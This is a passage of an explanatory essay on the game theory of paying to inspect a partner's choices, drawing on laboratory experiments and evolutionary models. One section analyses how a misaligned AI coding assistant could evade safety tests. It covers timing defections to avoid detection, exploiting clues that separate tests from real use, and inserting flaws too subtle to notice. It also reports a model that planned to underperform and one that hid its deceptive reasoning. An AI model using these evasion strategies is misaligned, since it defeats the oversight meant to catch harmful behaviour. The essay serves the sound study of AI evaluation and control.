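The prospect of a free look at its program deterred Bobble if Alice had at least a 5/6 chance of getting one. Here, Bobble would only have to believe she had that chance.

| Model | What the observer pays for | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
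| Inspection as in Alice's original game | One inspection at a fixed price | The agent's exact action |
| Solan and Yariv | A more reliable report | A report that may be wrong |
| Young and Belmonte | A higher chance of an answer | Either the truth or nothing |
| Halpern and Pass | Nothing | A change of plan, if it leaks |

### Testing one copy and deploying another

In Alice's game, an inspection shows what the AI will do with her money, but a behavioural test shows only what the AI did in the test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues study this difference in an evaluation game, where a company tests one copy of an AI and deploys a second copy if it likes the result. If the tests are realistic enough, the second copy can't tell whether it is in a test or in real use, and it doesn't remember passing any tests. Game theorists call this imperfect recall.

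Kovařík and colleagues apply the game to a coding assistant. On each task, the assistant can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing code with a security flaw. The company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write flawed code once deployed. The company runs it on 1,000 tests and, only if it never defects in them, deploys it and uses it 10,000 times.

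A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. The strength of this one depends on what a misaligned assistant can do. In the table, the assistant cares only about how many flaws it introduces in real use. The first three rows are from Kovařík and colleagues, and the last three are worked out here from their model.

| A misaligned assistant that… | Chance of passing all tests | Flawed programs once deployed |
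|---|---|---|
| defects on 1% of tasks, whatever the circumstances | 0.004% | 100 |
| always knows whether it is in a test | 100% | 10,000 |
| can never tell | 37% | 10 |
| recognises 90% of tests but no real tasks | 37% | 100 |
| recognises 1% of real tasks but no tests | 100% | 100 |
| can add subtle flaws that the company never notices | 100% | 10,000, all subtle |

The first row is the naive safety case, which assumes that a misaligned assistant defects at a fixed rate, on 1 per cent of tasks. Such an assistant will almost certainly defect at least once in 1,000 tests, so the odds that an assistant with a perfect score is misaligned are less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that defected on only one task in 10,000 would pass about nine times in ten, and a strategic one would choose its rate of defection to suit the test.

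If the assistant can always recognise a test, it complies 1,000 times and then defects 10,000 times. Passing the tests shows at most that it can write secure code, not that it will when it isn't being tested.

If the assistant can never tell where it is, it has to choose one probability of defection, p, for tests and real tasks alike. A higher p means more flaws if the company deploys it but a lower chance that it will. On average, it produces

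(1 − p)^1000 · 10,000p

flaws, which is highest when p is 1 in 1,001. The assistant then passes 37 per cent of the time and introduces about ten flaws. If it also valued being deployed for its own sake, it would be more careful. By the formula of Kovařík and colleagues, it would never defect if each task on which it complied were worth at least a thousandth as much to it as a task on which it defected.

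This result is much better for the company, but even occasional clues can undo it. Suppose that 1 per cent of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test, such as a reference to an event later than the tests. The assistant can introduce flaws only in these tasks and comply on all others. It will then pass every test and introduce 100 flaws, and adding more tests won't catch it. This strategy is worthwhile for the assistant if more than about one real task in 1,000 contains such a clue.

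Clues in the tests are less damaging. If the assistant recognises 900 of the 1,000 tests, it can safely comply in those, so only the other 100 put it at risk. It then defects about ten times as often, as it would if there were only 100 tests. If fewer than one test in 1,000 is convincing, it does best to defect whenever it sees no sign of a test.

The last row is about the company's ability to recognise bad code. If the assistant can introduce a flaw that nobody would notice, it has no reason to comply, even in tests. It also has no reason to risk an obvious flaw unless the obvious flaw is worth about 1,000 times as much to it as a subtle one.

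False alarms are a problem here too, because even a well-meaning assistant makes mistakes. If it accidentally wrote flawed code once in 1,000 tasks, it would fail the company's test 63 per cent of the time. The company could allow a few flaws, but a misaligned assistant could then introduce that many and pass them off as accidents.

Kovařík and colleagues present these models as illustrations and warn against applying their numbers directly to real systems. In particular, a company could make the damage as small as it liked by running enough tests, as the third row might suggest, only if the assistant never found a reliable clue and the company never missed a flaw.

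### Screening and disciplining

Tests can help the principal by screening, which keeps bad systems out of use, or by disciplining, which makes them behave better in use. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) studies both effects in a model where the principal can't punish the AI or restrict its options. The AI's alignment is fixed in advance, but a misaligned AI chooses when to misbehave.

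In the coding example, tests both screen and discipline an assistant that can't recognise them. They screen it out 63 per cent of the time. If it passes, it defects on ten tasks instead of 10,000 because it had to be careful in the tests. Doubling the number of tests would make it defect half as often, so it would defect on about five tasks after passing, but the tests would still screen it out only 63 per cent of the time.

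An assistant that regarded compliance as worse than not being deployed would be less patient and would defect so often that the tests would almost certainly catch it. For this assistant, the tests would work mainly by screening. Chen and colleagues find more generally that a principal who can commit to a testing procedure can screen or discipline as well as she likes by adding tests. Screening still works if the AI gets some clues about whether it is being tested. It also works if the principal can't commit, though testing then helps only if the AI has imperfect recall.

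Alice's gain from inspecting Bobble comes entirely from discipline, since screening only pays for the fee. If she were dealing with many firms whose honesty was fixed, inspection could only screen them. Suppose that 30 per cent are dishonest and an inspection misses one dishonest program in five. If she inspects every time, she averages

0.7 · 25 − 0.3 · 0.2 · 100 − 7 = 4.5

whereas without inspection she would do best to walk out. The same inspection would be useless against Bobble, because 20 per cent is above the one-in-six limit. An inspector who tests her method on a sample of known bad programs may therefore find that it pays for itself, and still be unable to deter a firm that knows how often it fails.

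Screening and disciplining also differ in how much firms should know about inspections. Alice can screen firms that have never heard of inspections, and their ignorance may even help, since they won't try to fool her. But she can discipline Bobble only if it expects her to inspect.

### How well AI systems recognise tests

By mid-2025, language models could recognise some tests, but not reliably. Benchmarks of situational awareness measure how well a model understands its own circumstances, and Kovařík and colleagues describe the models' scores on them as more than trivial but not impressive.

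They reproduce a case from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment, and it planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that the situation looked like a test of its ethics and gave the right answers, so a tester who saw only the answers would have found nothing wrong.

This was a single case, found only because the model wrote down its reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues also report that when OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the reasoning but kept the behaviour. Written reasoning may therefore reveal only some of the cases in which a model recognises a test.

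An AI can defeat tests without reasoning about them. In an experiment with digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves and evolve), researchers measured reproduction rates during test periods and tried to eliminate the organisms that multiplied too fast. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

The evidence from 2025 probably understates how well newer models can recognise tests, since Kovařík and colleagues expected this ability to improve along with others. More capable AI could also help developers write more realistic tests, and it isn't clear whether recognition or realism will improve faster. Sceptics doubt that test recognition is much of a problem, because developers may always be able to make tests indistinguishable from real use or detect deception by examining a model's internal workings. Others expect testing to fail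 completely for very advanced AI and worry that work on better tests will create a false sense of security. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

Developers can also restrict the real tasks to ones that look like the tests, instead of making the tests look like real tasks. In the coding example, this would mean refusing any request that contains a clue that never appeared in the tests. The assistant would be less useful, but it would have fewer chances to learn that it was no longer in a test.

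## Which equilibrium do people and learning agents reach?

Standard arguments about small mistakes favour the inspection equilibrium over walking out. In related games, people and simulated players often cooperate even when they must pay to check on each other. But none of the studies below directly tests Alice's situation, a one-shot game in which one player can pay to see the other's choice before deciding whether to trust.

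### What small mistakes do to the walk-out equilibria

Game theorists often choose between equilibria by checking which ones still hold when players occasionally make mistakes. The calculations below apply two of their tests to the standard example and don't come from a published analysis.

The weaker test, trembling-hand perfection, requires only that each player's strategy remain a best reply under at least one pattern of rare mistakes in which every action has some chance of happening. Suppose that Bobble always betrays and Alice always walks out. Her alternatives would lose her at least 7, so a rare lapse into honesty by Bobble doesn't change her choice. Bobble is in a more delicate position. It earns nothing whatever it does, so even a tiny chance of a mistake by Alice determines its best reply:

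- If she trusts blindly by mistake, betrayal earns Bobble 125 more than honesty.
- If she inspects by mistake, honesty earns it 25 more than betrayal.

Betrayal is therefore still a best reply unless Alice makes more than five mistaken inspections for each mistaken act of blind trust. The walk-out equilibrium passes if she makes both mistakes equally often. The equilibria in which Bobble is sometimes honest also pass, if the ratio is exactly five to one.

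Properness is a stricter test, and no walk-out equilibrium passes it. It requires players to make mistakes that lose them more much less often than mistakes that lose them less, with the ratio growing without limit as all mistakes become rarer. In every walk-out equilibrium, Bobble betrays at least 72 per cent of the time. If it betrays 72 per cent of the time, Alice would lose 65 on average by trusting blindly and nothing by inspecting. If it always betrays, she would lose 100 by trusting blindly and 7 by inspecting. Blind trust is always the larger loss, so mistaken inspections must outnumber it by far more than five to one. Honesty is then Bobble's best reply, which contradicts its betraying at least 72 per cent of the time.

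So no walk-out equilibrium is proper. Roger Myerson proved that every finite game has at least one proper equilibrium, so the inspection equilibrium must be proper. The same argument works at any positive price below $20,000.

Properness assumes players are extremely sensitive to costs. The quantal-response equilibrium from *The Fragility of Commitment* makes a milder assumption and gives the same result. Suppose a $10,000 advantage makes a player 2.7 times as likely to choose the better of two actions as the worse. In the standard example, Alice then inspects 69 per cent of the time, walks out 24 per cent and trusts blindly 7 per cent, while Bobble betrays 30 per cent of the time. Alice averages 6.4 and Bobble 16.4, both well above zero. As the players become more accurate, their behaviour approaches the inspection equilibrium, never the walk-out one.

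These arguments deserve only moderate weight. Clients rarely hire a programmer by accident, but they may well accept an offer without thinking. If careless trust is more than a fifth as common as unplanned inspection, Bobble has a reason to stay dishonest. Adding an action nobody would sensibly choose can also change which equilibria are proper, a known technical weakness of properness.

### How sure Alice needs to be

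Alice might be unsure which equilibrium Bobble expects. Suppose she thinks Bobble is either following the inspection equilibrium, with a 7 per cent chance of betrayal, or certain to betray her. Inspecting is better than walking out if she thinks the first is more than 30 per cent likely. At a price of $1,000, the threshold is only 4 per cent, but at $19,000 it is 94 per cent. Both equilibria exist at all three prices, but the more an inspection costs, the more confident she must be that Bobble is following the inspection equilibrium.

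So the slight doubts that Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer rely on to make observation worthwhile may not be enough. At $7,000, Alice needs at least a 28 per cent chance that the program is honest, and the chance may be much lower for a firm with a bad reputation.

### Laboratory leaders and followers

In *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested costly observation in the laboratory. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders kept their advantage only when the observation fee was low, which fits a mixed equilibrium that exists only at low fees. The result doesn't settle the matter for Alice, since a follower in these games has to respond to the leader and can't refuse the deal.

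Huck and Müller provide more detailed evidence from an experiment in which followers got a free signal of the leader's choice. They divided 120 economics students into three groups, each with 20 leaders and 20 followers. The signal was always right in the first group, right 99 per cent of the time in the second and right 90 per cent of the time in the third. Everyone played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

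A leader earned 4.80 if he chose the commitment action S and the follower matched it, but 3.20 if both chose C. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose S.

| Round | Signal always right | Wrong 1% of the time | Wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Leaders in the two noisy groups learned to commit, whereas Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that they would move towards C. In the group with the most noise, first-round play appeared to support Bagwell's prediction, and leaders moved away from it only with experience. Huck and Müller attribute the decline in the first group to boredom, because the students understood the game after two rounds.

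The followers mostly took the signal at face value, more often than the mixed equilibrium predicts. At 10 per cent noise, they should have played S after 37.5 per cent of C signals, because the signal might be wrong. By Huck and Müller's counts, they did so only 7 times in 48. Their trust in the signal made commitment even more profitable for the leaders.

This is encouraging for Bobble's honesty if Alice inspects, since a client who believes what she sees rewards an honest program. It provides little evidence about whether she would pay to inspect, because these followers got their signals for free.

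People may also be slow to see how information changes an opponent's behaviour. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) let bargainers commit to not seeing the other side's demand. As theory predicts, they did so, but only after a long period of learning. A principal who would be better off unable to inspect, as in the earlier commitment game, might take just as long to notice.

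### Paying to check on a partner

The laboratory game with payoffs most like Alice's is in *Trust, but verify?* (Goeschl and Jarke, 2014), where 152 students in Heidelberg played in fixed pairs for twelve rounds. In each round, the principal could take an outside option, which gave both players 15 tokens, or trust the agent. An agent who honoured the trust kept 25 tokens and gave the principal 30, while one who betrayed it kept 50 and left the principal with 5.

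In one group, principals automatically learned what the agent had done. In a second group, they had to ask, but asking was free. In a third group, asking cost 5 tokens, one-third of what a principal gained from an honest deal. Agents knew that a principal could check on them but never learned whether she had.

| | Automatic information | Free checks | Checks cost 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18 | 28 | 30 |
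| How often principals trusted | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| How often they checked after trusting | Always informed | 100% | 46.9% |
| Joint payoff per round, after fees | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

The fee had no significant effect on trust, although Goeschl and Jarke had predicted that it would reduce it. Principals who could check for free did so at all 233 opportunities. Those who had to pay checked 119 times out of 254, mostly in the early rounds. After the fifth round, they trusted without checking more often than they checked. They checked less often only if earlier checks had shown that the agent was honest.

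Some agents took advantage of this. In the group with the fee, the principals' share of the joint payoff fell from 47 per cent in the first six rounds to 39 per cent in the last six. In the other two groups, it fell only to about 45 per cent. On average, agents who honoured the trust estimated a 68 per cent chance of being checked, while those who betrayed it estimated 47 per cent. The principals seem not to have anticipated this. They expected about as much honesty with the fee as without it, as though each agent had a fixed character that a few early checks would reveal.

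The main difference from Alice's game is that these principals checked after trusting, so paying the fee could not prevent a loss in that round and only helped them decide whether to trust the same agent again. In a single-round game, checking would have been useless. Even with twelve rounds, purely selfish players who all know each other to be selfish would never trust. Goeschl and Jarke attribute the trust to the principals' belief that some agents are honest even in the last round, which gives the other agents a reason to imitate the honest ones for a while.

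The experiment also lacked a group in which principals couldn't learn what the agent had done. It shows that a fee for checking didn't destroy trust, but not how much trust the option to check created.

A direct test could use the same payoffs but let principals pay the 5 tokens before trusting and match them with a new agent each time. Compared with the outside option, a principal gains 15 if the agent is honest and loses 10 if the agent betrays, while an agent gains 10 from honesty or 35 from betrayal. In the inspection equilibrium, principals would inspect 71 per cent of the time and agents would choose betrayal 50 per cent of the time. At any fee above 6 tokens, inspection and trust should both disappear. If agents betrayed much less often than the equilibrium rate, conscience or habit would explain their honesty better than the threat of inspection.

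Not all employees respond to inspection as selfish players would. Goeschl and Jarke cite a field experiment in which Nagin and colleagues varied the chance that an employer would audit call-centre workers' sales figures. Most workers cheated more when audits became rarer, but a significant share did not. Goeschl and Jarke also cite a laboratory study by Dickinson and Villeval, in which closer monitoring made people work harder but was less effective when the same two people dealt with each other repeatedly. The workers in both studies knew the monitoring rate, whereas Bobble has to guess it.

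### Moving first without anyone seeing

*Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (Capra, Holt and Lin, 2025) examined whether the order of moves matters when the second player can't see the first player's choice. If it does, an agent might win trust just by committing first. Each participant made one-shot decisions in four games without feedback. Two were versions of a trust game, one in which the principal moved first and one in which the agent did.

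The order made no significant difference to either player in the trust game. It did matter in the other pair of games, which were versions of the Traveler's Dilemma. In these games, two players claim compensation and the lower claim earns a bonus. The equilibrium choice is the lowest possible claim, which 37 per cent of first movers made, compared with 15 per cent of second movers.

These data support treating Alice's original game as simultaneous. If Bobble fixes its program before she decides, the timing alone is unlikely to persuade her to trust it. The data don't show how inspection affects play, because nobody could pay to see anything.

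### When checking less helps cooperation

Goeschl and Jarke's principals checked often at first and less once they had seen honest behaviour. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary model to study whether such a habit can spread. Its players meet in repeated games and copy others who earn more. In each round, each player cooperates or defects, and can learn the other's choice only by paying.

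Players can always cooperate, always defect or use tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so pays for a check every round. The model adds two strategies based on trust:

- A trusting cooperator plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber the others by three. It then cooperates without checking in three rounds out of four. If a later check reveals a defection, it returns to tit-for-tat for good.
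- A trusting defector cooperates until the partner would normally have stopped checking every round, and then always defects.

In a game of 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, a trusting cooperator makes about 15 checks, while tit-for-tat makes 50. If each check costs 0.25 and mutual cooperation pays 1 per round, the trusting cooperator saves almost 9 over the game. Perret and colleagues find that in the prisoner's dilemma, adding the two trust-based strategies raises cooperation at every price they studied, even though one of them is designed to exploit the other. But at high prices, players who always defect become the most common.

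Checking less also helps when players make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds, while a trusting cooperator often doesn't notice the defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, checking less helped most when players made mistakes in 2 to 3 per cent of rounds.

But players can check too little. When Perret and colleagues reduced the later checks from one round in four to one in twenty-five, cooperation fell in the prisoner's dilemma. This is because, by their payoff formula, a trusting defector exploits its partner for about 21 rounds of a 50-round game before a check exposes it or the game ends, compared with about four rounds at the higher rate. In games with less temptation to defect, the same reduction increased cooperation.

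In coordination games such as the stag hunt, where the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, the trust-based strategies had little effect unless players made mistakes. Tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started, and players who always cooperated then took over without paying for checks.

Alice can rely less on this kind of trust. She inspects before the deal instead of after it, and one betrayal costs her as much as four honest deals earn her. She also deals with Bobble only once, so she has no record to justify inspecting less. Perret and colleagues compare the trusting defector to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

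### Why learning may never settle

Even if Alice and Bobble get close to the inspection equilibrium, learning may not keep them there. Suppose many clients deal with many firms. If fewer than 7 per cent of the firms are dishonest, clients who trust blindly do better than those who inspect, so blind trust spreads. Once more than one client in six trusts blindly, dishonest firms do better than honest ones and their numbers grow, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

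Ishikawa and Fontanari analyse this cycle in the law-enforcement game. Each player compares its payoff from one encounter with that of a random peer, and may copy the peer if the peer did better. With infinitely many players, the shares of criminals and inspectors circle around the mixed equilibrium forever. In a finite population, random fluctuations move the shares off this cycle until one behaviour dies out in each group, and it can't return because players only copy what others are doing.

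Under these rules, play can't settle at the mixed equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that crime is most likely to take over when the penalty is moderate. It tends to die out when the penalty is very high or only slightly larger than the gain from crime.

Their strangest result concerns a handful of inspectors facing a very large number of citizens. Everyone eventually becomes a criminal if crime starts below the rate at which inspection is worthwhile, but crime disappears if it starts above that rate. The equations suggest that this happens because the small group of inspectors changes its behaviour much faster than the citizens do. When crime is rare, all the inspectors stop inspecting before crime has time to grow, and no active inspector is left for the others to copy.

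If the same thing happened in Alice's market, a few clients facing many mostly honest firms could all stop inspecting, and the firms would then learn to steal. But Alice could leave the market as theft increased, an option that has no counterpart in the law-enforcement game. A client who occasionally tried an inspection would also keep inspection from disappearing. The result is therefore a warning about markets where clients only imitate each other, not a prediction that cooperation will collapse.

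### Language models that read each other's code

Since 2025, researchers have put language models into games in which players can read each other's programs, as in program equilibrium. Inspection in these games is mutual and free, so the experiments don't show whether one side would pay to inspect the other.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models can understand such programs. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

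The model's overall error rates of 12 and 16 per cent are just below the one-in-six limit on missed programs in the standard example. The comparison is loose, because the published accuracy combines misses with false alarms and nobody wrote these strategies to fool an inspector. Models also made significantly more mistakes on programs that choose at random, which Bobble might use. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they would probably also write programs that are better at deceiving an inspector.

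Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of an open-weight model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each side read the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, and the two new programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped.

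The last group attempted exploitation the most and was the only one to use feints, but it didn't earn substantially more than its opponents. The group told not to deceive relied heavily on countermeasures against exploitation. This suggests that open code gives honest players some protection, at least when both sides write their programs with the same model and can respond to what happened before. Bobble, by contrast, submits one program, and Alice doesn't get another chance if she misreads it.

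Mutual transparency doesn't guarantee cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning failed to converge to cooperative equilibria.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model read the opponent's code, write a program in response, and repeatedly revise that program based on its payoff and a set of software tests. The method solved several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. Players in such games mainly need to know what the other will do, and a program gains little by departing from a plan it has revealed. Alice's problem is harder because Bobble gains $125,000 by betraying a client who trusts it without inspecting it.
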